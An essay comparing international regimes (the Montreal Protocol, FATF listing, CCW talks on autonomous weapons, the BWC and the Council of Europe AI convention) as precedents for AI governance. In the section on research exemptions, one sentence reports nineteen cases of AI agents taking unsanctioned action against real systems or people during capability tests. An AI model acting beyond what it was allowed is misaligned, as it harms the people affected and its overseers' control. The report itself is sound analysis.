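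Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol are "binding on all Parties", including those that voted against them, and normally take effect six months after formal notification, according to the article quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. In June 1990 the members agreed in London to phase out CFCs by 2000. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) cite the Article 6 assessments as the basis for the decision and give 7 March 1991 as the date it took effect. The amendment adopted at the same meeting needed ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992. That November, in Copenhagen, members brought the developed countries' CFC deadline forward to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the Copenhagen adjustments also bound every member.

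The panels' advice was never binding by itself, but members could turn it into law through adjustments, which didn't have to wait for each national parliament. Members have always adopted adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote may still have helped, because a government that others can outvote gains less by holding out. Under the climate convention, by contrast, a few governments can block a decision.

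### Trade limits and a fund

The protocol also made it costly for countries not to join. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. The import ban later covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it complied with the protocol's controls.

As more countries joined, non-members lost both suppliers and customers. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the threat of trade limits was credible because members' own companies gained from applying them. When one country cut production, the limits prevented another from taking over its customers, which would have hurt the first country's producers without helping the ozone layer. South Korea, which had a growing electronics and appliance industry, joined in 1992,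 and observers at the time gave the trade limits as a main reason.

China and India objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage and would now sell them the expensive substitutes. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 members created a Multilateral Fund to pay the additional costs of switching. A refrigerator factory, for example, could get money for new equipment, but not for an expansion it had planned anyway. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with a further $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

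When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline, members restricted its exports of the chemicals and made international aid depend on progress. By the end of 2000, Russia had closed its CFC plants with foreign funding. Measurements revealed a later violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

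### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the mid-1970s it promised to stop if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, and it began looking for substitutes. It shelved most of the search around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely.

In September 1986, DuPont and the main American industry group backed international limits. They had a commercial reason. After a lawsuit by environmental campaigners, the Environmental Protection Agency had to decide whether to impose further domestic rules, and American companies preferred a treaty that would also restrict their European competitors.

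DuPont still opposed deep cuts on 4 March 1988, when its chief executive told a group of senators that the evidence did not call for them. Eleven days later, a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

The new evidence explains the timing, but the protocol had already changed DuPont's prospects. Governments had agreed to halve the CFC market, so the business could no longer grow. Substitutes would be more expensive, and companies that developed them early could expect better margins than they earned on CFCs, whose patents had long expired. DuPont would probably have found it harder to act on the same evidence if its competitors had been free to keep selling CFCs.

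### Were substitutes simply close at hand?

The rival explanation is that ozone was an easy problem. Five companies made all the CFCs in the United States, and fewer than thirty made most of the world's supply. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales. Cheap alternatives to CFC spray cans already existed. A 1988 US government estimate put the national cost of controlling CFCs at about $21 billion and the benefits, mostly avoided deaths from skin cancer, in the trillions. On those figures, the United States would have gained even by acting alone.

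The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997) that countries reduced CFC emissions in the late 1980s before the Montreal Protocol required them to. In their view, the protocol largely recorded cuts that governments were willing to make for their own reasons, which would make its apparent influence a selection effect.

This explanation works well for the original 50 percent cut, especially for spray cans, but is weaker for refrigeration, foam and electronics. In 1987 no company was making the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators on a commercial scale. Producers had said they could develop substitutes within several years but had little reason to invest while CFCs remained cheap and legal. Within months of the signing, competing producers began to share the cost of safety tests on the new chemicals. The limits therefore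 helped speed up the development of substitutes.

National interest also doesn't explain why so many developing countries joined a regime whose benefits would mostly arrive decades later. The fund and the trade limits probably explain more. Agreement was possible because the chemicals had few producers and there were potential substitutes, and the regime's design made the cuts deeper, faster and nearly universal. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals.

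### A standard-setter without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is not based on a treaty. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to study how to stop drug traffickers from laundering money, or disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. Its work now also covers terrorist financing and the funding of weapons programmes. In its forty recommendations, the FATF asks governments to criminalise money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to verify their customers' identities, and set up offices that receive reports of suspicious transactions.

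Only 39 members set these standards, but most other countries have promised through regional bodies to follow them. FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in the network. The political scientist Julia Morse, in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, called the arrangement very unequal because most countries have to comply with rules they didn't help write.

Officials from other governments and international bodies evaluate each country. They study its laws, visit, and rate its compliance with each recommendation on a four-level scale, from compliant to non-compliant. They also rate how well its system works in practice. FATF publishes the report after its members discuss it. The Center on Law and Globalization's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), a review of the International Monetary Fund's part in these evaluations, found that both assessors and assessed countries take them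 seriously.

A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for public listing, but it first gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress but agrees to an action plan, FATF puts it on the "grey list". In June, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions, including Kenya, Vietnam, Bolivia, Kuwait and Monaco. In October, FATF removed Monaco and three others but put Vietnam on notice over slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

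The much shorter "blacklist" still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks governments to apply countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as refusing to let their banks open branches, but asks only for closer checks on Myanmar.

### How banks impose the cost

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, and FATF has no power over banks. But national regulators, which do, require banks to examine risky customers more closely, and a customer's country is one of the easiest signs of risk to enter into a bank's software. Standard Chartered, a British bank, had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches.

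After each FATF meeting, FinCEN, the American financial crime regulator, tells banks how the lists have changed. *Financial Action Task Force Identifies Jurisdictions with Anti-Money Laundering* (FinCEN, 2026) reminds banks of their legal duty to check the accounts they hold for foreign banks. It also warns them against "wholesale or indiscriminate de-risking", which means dropping whole groups of customers to avoid checking them. A bank may still drop them if the extra checks cost more than the business earns. The market's reaction to the lists therefore depends partly on binding national law in the major financial centres.

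Banks in the listed country then face delays and higher charges when dealing with foreign banks. They often respond by lobbying their government for stricter rules, which industries rarely do. In the Philippines, according to Morse, listing had little effect on foreign bank lending at first, but lending fell sharply when FATF threatened a more serious listing. Companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad became important advocates of reform.

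### Listing and new laws

Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) tests whether this pressure changes legislation by comparing how quickly listed and unlisted countries criminalized terrorist financing after the present listing process began in 2010. In her Burkle Center talk, which also drew on her later book, Morse said almost all listed countries had a strong law within 60 months, compared with about 25 percent of unlisted ones. Listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law.

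Part of the difference arose because the listed countries had more to fix. In 2009 about 20 percent of the countries that FATF never listed already had strong laws, while none of the later-listed countries did. Passing the law was one way to get off the list. However, general concern about terrorism can't easily explain why the listed countries moved faster than Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list. Morse also found that countries that relied heavily on cross-border banking acted fastest, as we would expect if they acted because they feared losing it.

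The number of countries with strong laws rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 in 2015. Few non-binding standards have spread into national law so quickly.

### How much capital leaves

The best-known estimate of the financial cost comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by IMF researchers Kida and Paetzold. It uses quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 from 89 mostly emerging and developing countries. Missing data reduced the main sample to 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had listed.

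Capital flows depend on many things besides listing, such as interest rates, growth and investors' appetite for risk. Counting combinations and variations, the researchers had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used a method called double-selection lasso, which first selects the variables that best predict capital inflows, then separately selects those that best predict listing. An ordinary regression then estimates the effect of listing while holding both sets constant. Selecting the variables separately makes the researchers less likely to miss something that affects both a country's inflows and its chance of being listed.

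Inflows were lower by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP on average (95 percent confidence interval: about 4.6 to 10.5 percent). For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, that would be about $1.9 billion less foreign capital per quarter. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans all fell.

The estimate covers the quarter of the listing announcement and the three quarters on each side of it. When Kida and Paetzold narrowed this to one quarter on each side, the fall shrank to 4.8 percent. Listings made up only about 0.7 percent of the observations. The method also can't correct for events missing from the data, such as a banking scandal that both frightens investors and leads to the listing.

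*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer paper, estimates a much smaller drop in bank and capital inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million per quarter in the same imaginary country. It also tested for a sudden change when the list was published and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which is harder to attribute to slow economic decline. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows returned.

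Other evidence is less consistent. Kida and Paetzold cite a study of the SWIFT payment network that found listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, but also several studies that found little or no effect. Morse's estimate that foreign bank lending fell by around 15 percent relied on ten listed countries. With data on all 47 countries that FATF listed during the period, the estimated fall is less than 3 percent and no longer statistically significant. Banks also use many other lists and buy information about individual customers from private firms, so FATF's list may often add little to what they already know.

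A government may still act on a threat that is exaggerated. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes businesses and campaigners warning of economic harm to push governments towards reform, and governments using the same warning against domestic opponents. The evidence that listing changes laws is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much economic harm listing causes.

### Laws on paper, crime in practice

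A government can pass a law to get off FATF's list and then neglect to enforce it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of states largely or fully comply with FATF's recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked documents showed that HSBC's Swiss bank had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. In field experiments, researchers posing as risky customers found that banks often failed to screen them properly, and wealthy countries were among the worst performers. FATF's latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether the rules work.

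There is little evidence that the rules have reduced crime. Morse finds that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later have fewer and less deadly attacks, but she accepts that their governments may have taken other measures at the same time. Nobody has reliable figures for how much money criminals launder. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of criminal proceeds. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results concern financial flows, not the amount of illicit activity.

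Poorer countries bear much of the harm. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the fall in inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks may now have one, according to Morse, and for a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Listing is only one cause, since stricter capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis also led banks to withdraw. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (Morse 2020) links those rules to less trade finance and lower exports in weaker economies. When banks withdraw, people who have done nothing wrong pay more to send money home or can't send it at all.

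The largest financial powers face much less pressure. FATF evaluators gave the United States a failing grade in 2016 for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF has never put the country on its grey list. Even if it did, few banks could stop dealing in dollars. An AI regime that used access to advanced chips as leverage would have the same weakness, because the countries that control the supply would be the hardest to pressure.

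## Autonomous weapons: talks under a consensus rule

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have no trade ban, fund or public list to back them, and the states with the most to lose from new rules can veto any result. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A drone that searches an area, picks out a tank and attacks it on its own meets this definition, but one that a pilot steers into the tank does not.

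Governments hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which 128 states have joined. It is a framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers.

### From informal meetings to a draft text

The CCW's members first held one informal meeting a year on autonomous weapons, from 2014 to 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, their five-yearly review conference created a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, and the group began work in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of delegations that take instructions from their capitals, unlike the human rights committees, whose members are independent experts.

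| Year | What CCW members agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the subject at informal meetings |
| 2016 | Set up a formal expert group |
| 2019 | Adopt eleven guiding principles and keep discussing a "normative and operational framework" |
| 2021 | Continue the discussions |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would bind |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, again without deciding whether it will bind |

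The 2019 principles include two points that few governments had denied: that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for using them.

At the 2021 review conference, many states tried and failed to start negotiations on binding rules. The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the countries that blocked the negotiations, while Amnesty International UK named Russia and the United States. Both accounts may be right. Consensus decisions have no recorded vote, so outsiders often have to rely on participants to learn who objected.

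The 2023 mandate gave the group three more years but only ten meeting days a year. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this committed the talks to a low level of ambition. Over the thirty days, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a single draft, known as the rolling text, after each round of comments.

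Support for negotiating on the basis of that draft grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement in favour. WILPF, a women's peace organization, reported that the number of supporters rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. By September there were 76, including 70 CCW members, or about 55 percent of the membership.

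### What delegates cut in September 2026

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, was fairly satisfied with the August draft. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) said that the draft's elements reflected areas of convergence among the group's members. A few weeks later, the group adopted a weaker version.

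Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Delegates removed the references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. The final report still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply.

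For companies, the most important loss was probably the reference to design and development. A rule on use applies mainly to commanders, who receive a finished weapon, while a rule on design would also affect the engineers who decide what the weapon can do and how well anyone can reconstruct its decisions afterwards.

### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, it told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Members will decide only after the drafting ends whether to make the instrument a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

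Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the wording through the week. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed.

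| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
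| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The loss of the word "protocol" on Friday night was probably more serious than Russia's refusal of "negotiate", which Løvold presents as the decisive moment. Losing "protocol" left open what kind of document the group is supposed to produce. Talks to "elaborate" a text, rather than "negotiate" one, can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted the binding text.

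Officials and campaigners disagreed about the result. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called it a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it an achievement but conceded that it might fall short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

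### How one state can block or dilute a text

Under the consensus rule, states can adopt a decision that some of them don't support, as long as none formally objects. The chair puts a text on the screen and asks for comments. If anyone objects to a phrase, delegates bracket it and look for another. They adopt the text once the objections stop.

A state can also use the consensus rule before any discussion of substance, by blocking the agenda, rules of procedure or list of observers that a conference must first agree on. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia held up proceedings on the first day of the November conference in a dispute over observers' rights. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, says states had used similar tactics at earlier CCW meetings, and that it was hard to find a delegation willing to chair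 the November conference.

Time pressure favours states that are willing to leave without a result. On the last evening of the September session, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch says the session ended early on Saturday. By then, a government that wanted a result had to accept the remaining objections or leave with nothing agreed.

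States can also let a text pass while limiting what it means. According to a United Nations transcript of that last day, Turkey said it was ready to join consensus. It added that "must" in the report only restated duties each state already had, that human control did not mean constant control of a weapon, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. If a court or a later conference cites the report as evidence of what states accept, Turkey can point to this statement.

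The consensus rule may not have been the only obstacle. A two-thirds majority of the CCW's members would have been 86 states, and only 70 had backed negotiations by September. During the November conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but openness is weaker than support, and some of those states may not have been CCW members. A vote might well have succeeded in November, though it would have been closer than campaigners implied when they spoke of a blocked majority.

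### Why some governments defend the rule

Defenders of consensus argue that it keeps the military powers in the talks. Russia and the United States would be unlikely to join talks in which smaller countries could outvote them on their own weapons, and a treaty without them would leave out much of the world's military technology. Switzerland, which supports negotiations, considers the CCW the most suitable forum for them.

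The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers supports this view. In 1995 members agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had deployed them widely. The United States, Russia and China all later joined. But blinding lasers offered little military advantage, so countries gave up little by accepting the ban. Downs and colleagues raised this problem about treaties in general. Autonomous weapons seem likely to offer much larger advantages, and armies are already buying them.

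A military power also gives up very little by joining talks whose outcome it can veto. Its participation helps other states only if it might eventually agree to a limit, and twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons have produced no clear example of a military power doing so.

### Moving to another forum

States that want stronger rules can go to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Its resolutions do not bind states, but they show how governments line up. The Assembly's disarmament committee has voted on autonomous weapons in each of these years:

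| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |

Support has remained very broad but has not grown, and the United States has changed sides. Many governments that vote for these resolutions still prefer to work through the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2025) notes that the 2025 resolution urged CCW members to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation".

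The General Assembly can also adopt a text that a few states have blocked. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. This was possible because negotiators had already finished the treaty, whereas the talks on autonomous weapons have so far produced only a list of elements.

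The other option is to negotiate outside the UN. In May 1996, CCW members tightened their protocol on landmines but didn't ban them. That October, Canada invited interested governments to write a ban within about a year. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in December. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiations. Governments adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

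The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Even so, members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost disappeared. The treaty was not the only cause, since the United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the danger from Russia.

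A separate treaty can also strengthen its members' position in the original forum. In 2011 the United States and other major producers backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About fifty states rejected it because it would have given new legal cover to weapons that their own treaty prohibited. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons had no such treaty in November 2026, which may help explain why they kept making concessions until 3:30 a.m.

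UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, reported in 2021 that the deadlock had led people to recognize a need for the kind of action that produced the earlier bans. Governments still kept the talks in the CCW. Inspectors can count and destroy landmines, but autonomy is partly software, which a manufacturer could add to a remotely piloted drone with an update. A treaty on autonomous weapons among states that don't make them would therefore be harder to verify than the landmine ban and might change less.

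### The Biological Weapons Convention

Verification has been the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. It bans an entire class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. On the last day of a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for almost a year. Members have not negotiated on the protocol since.

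They still have a voluntary substitute. Since 1987, states have filed yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Filing is politically expected, but there is no legal penalty for failing to file. For more than thirty years, fewer than half of the members filed in a typical year, and the share has only recently risen slightly above half. No international body checks whether the declarations are accurate.

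The argument over trade secrets has come up again in the talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Turkey said that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Inspectors of frontier AI would need access to much the same material.

### What the talks have changed

Governments now share more vocabulary than they did in 2014. The September report describes autonomous weapons by what they can do. The chair explained that members had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. Under the agreed description, a drone that can choose targets alone falls into the category even if its manufacturer says it designed the drone for a human operator. However, the report presents this as a working description that doesn't limit future definitions.

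Some of the shared language in the talks came from national policy. The rolling text requires "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026, carrying a Reuters report). The American defence department had required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, two years before the talks began. The talks therefore can't have caused the American policy, though they may have spread the idea to other governments.

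There is little direct evidence of changed national policy. In 2020 the group's chair asked states how they would apply the guiding principles at home, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Conventional weapons* lists Switzerland's reply. Preparing such a reply can make defence and foreign ministries work out a common position, but the reply doesn't show that an army cancelled a weapon or changed how it used one.

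By the two tests for a ratchet, the talks have stagnated. The mandates have become more specific and the draft more detailed, but states have accepted no new limit on autonomous weapons, and armed forces are moving towards more autonomy. The Associated Press reports activists' claims that armed forces have in a few cases already used drones that can strike independently, though not yet widely. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, which gives each side a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack without that link.

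## The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe took about two years to finish the first binding international treaty on AI, while the talks on autonomous weapons have run for twelve without producing a treaty. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. Its statute excludes national defence, so the AI treaty does not cover weapons. Its members negotiated the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Like the climate and tobacco conventions, it provides for a conference of the parties, but its conference can only advise.

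### What governments must do

Most duties in the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) begin with "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". The measures must serve aims such as privacy, equality, transparency and accountability. Because of the word "maintain", a government whose existing laws serve an aim need not do anything new. The official explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms this and adds that the measures can be administrative or non-binding, and that the convention creates no new human rights.

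Some articles are more specific. If a welfare agency uses an AI system to pick out claims for a fraud investigation, Article 14 requires that a claimant whose benefits stop can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess and reduce the system's risks, including monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Governments must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, though each decides for itself. Article 26 requires each party to have an independent oversight body with enough powers, expertise and money to do its work.

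These duties are binding, but they mostly require a government to have measures of some kind. A government that did nothing would clearly breach the convention, but proving that a government had done too little would be much harder.

### Where frontier labs fall outside

A party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. If a lab runs a chatbot for a tax office, the convention covers that work. For everything else that companies do, Article 3 requires a party to "address risks and impacts" but lets it choose how. In a formal declaration, the party either undertakes to apply the convention's main chapters to private companies or promises "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, voluntary measures can be enough. A government could therefore argue that it meets this duty by encouraging labs to follow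 a code of conduct.

Three signatories had filed such declarations by October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Norway and the EU will apply the main chapters to companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to file theirs. A party may change its declaration at any time, and the drafters expected governments to cover companies more fully as their regulation developed. But no rule prevents a party from switching to the weaker option, whereas each new pledge under the Paris Agreement has to be stronger than the last.

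The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out, although those activities must still comply with international law. A model with both civilian and security uses remains covered for its civilian uses. The convention would therefore cover a lab's sale of a model to hospitals even if the lab's work with the same model for an intelligence agency were exempt.

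Research is probably the more important exemption for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a company releases a system, the convention in principle also covers how the company designed it. But a lab trains a model and first discovers what it can do before release, and some of the most serious risks arise at that stage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute of nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during capability tests. The convention arguably covers such tests, because breaking into a real system can violate someone's privacy, but a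 test that stays inside the lab remains exempt even if it reveals a dangerous capability.

It is also unclear whether "made available for use" covers a new model that only a company's employees use for months before the company sells it.

No article of the convention deals specifically with general-purpose models, although its definition of an AI system, which the drafters took from the OECD, is broad enough to include them. The convention sets no threshold of computing power or capability above which stricter duties apply, and it does not require labs to report serious incidents or protect their models from theft. Article 16 requires governments to consider a system's "context and intended use", which suits a welfare agency's fraud detector better than a model with many uses. The risks listed in the article concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A model that helped someone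 build a biological weapon would threaten the right to life, so a determined government could cover that risk under Article 16, but the convention provides little guidance for doing so.

### A conference that can advise

The conference could fill some of these gaps, since it may recommend how parties should interpret the convention. Its other powers are similarly soft.

| What the conference may do | Limit |
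|---|---|
| Recommend how to interpret and apply the convention | Recommendations do not bind, but parties should take them into account in good faith |
| Hold public hearings and work with outside groups | No power to make a company attend or hand over documents |
| Help parties settle disputes | Friendly settlement only |
| Propose amendments | The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve them, and every party must accept them |
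| Decide the form of national reports | No set procedure for examining the reports |

The convention is difficult to tighten because an amendment takes effect only if every party accepts it, unlike an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so willing states could add a protocol on frontier AI, but they would have to negotiate it as a new treaty.

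The conference has no fixed timetable. The Council of Europe's secretary general calls it when necessary, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks. It must agree on its own rules by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. It has no permanent committee of experts, though it can suggest ways to bring in expertise.

Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and "periodically" after that. The report must cover what the government has done about both public authorities and private companies, so even a government that relies on voluntary measures must describe them to the other parties. If the United States joined on those terms, it would have to explain in writing how it was addressing the risks from its own labs.

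The convention does not require anyone to examine or publish these reports. Like the tobacco convention, it therefore lacks the repeated questioning that seems to help in human rights. The conference could still introduce reviews through its own rules, much as the UN's human rights committees expanded their role.

In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the first states that ratify the convention to set the precedent for how much governments disclose. Detailed reports could become one of the convention's most useful results, but they could also discourage other states from joining.

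### HUDERIA, the companion method

The articles on risk do not explain how to assess it. For that, the Council of Europe worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, on a voluntary method called HUDERIA, short for human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. The negotiating committee published it in November 2024. Any government or company may use it, even if its country has not signed the convention.

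An organization starts an assessment by examining the setting in which it will use the system, to decide whether a full study is worthwhile. It then consults the people whom the system may affect. It judges how serious and how likely each possible harm is, how many people it would reach, and whether it could be reversed. It then writes a plan to prevent or reduce the harms, and it repeats the assessment when the system or its use changes. For the welfare agency's fraud detector, this might mean talking to claimants, finding that the system wrongly flags people with irregular incomes, and requiring a caseworker to check each flag before payments stop. The developer of a general-purpose model would struggle with the first step, because it doesn't know most of the settings in which people will use the model.

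There is some evidence that governments have begun using the method. Hoxtell reports that the Council of Europe has piloted it with members and observers and has helped smaller member states apply it. A training course in June 2025 attracted about 100 participants from 30 countries, some of them from small and medium-sized companies. Funding for more courses was uncertain. Attendance doesn't show that an organization changed or abandoned a system because of an assessment.

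The evidence on large AI companies is weaker still. Daws (2026) reported in October that the Council of Europe and Microsoft had agreed to work together on AI and responsible technological development. The Council of Europe (2026) presented the agreement as a way to promote human rights. The agreement shows that a major company is willing to deal with the organization, but it is not evidence that Microsoft assesses its models with HUDERIA.

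### One ratification out of five

The convention was not in force in October 2026, although some websites describe it as already in force. Overheid.nl listed 21 signatures and one ratification that month. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, during a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from countries that are.

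| Signatories, October 2026 | Number | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine | 15 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |
| Other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay | 5 | 0 |

None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three ratifications will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU European countries that have signed. Switzerland is one candidate. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) announced a September conference in Zurich that would cover the Swiss path to ratification.

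Even with quick ratifications, results would take years. If four more suitable signatories had ratified in mid-December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The conference would then have until April 2028 to agree on its rules, and the first national reports would be due by April 2029. Frontier models will probably have changed a great deal by then.

Parties can leave the convention faster than the Paris Agreement, which makes new members wait before they can withdraw. A party to the convention can withdraw at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect three to four months after it gives notice.

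### What the looser text bought

The choice over private companies was a concession to secure American participation. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies unless a state opted out. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for AI used by or for public bodies, partly because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. Britain, Canada and Japan supported them. The Commission managed to add a requirement that each state address AI risks from private companies and declare how it will do so. The United States and Britain signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

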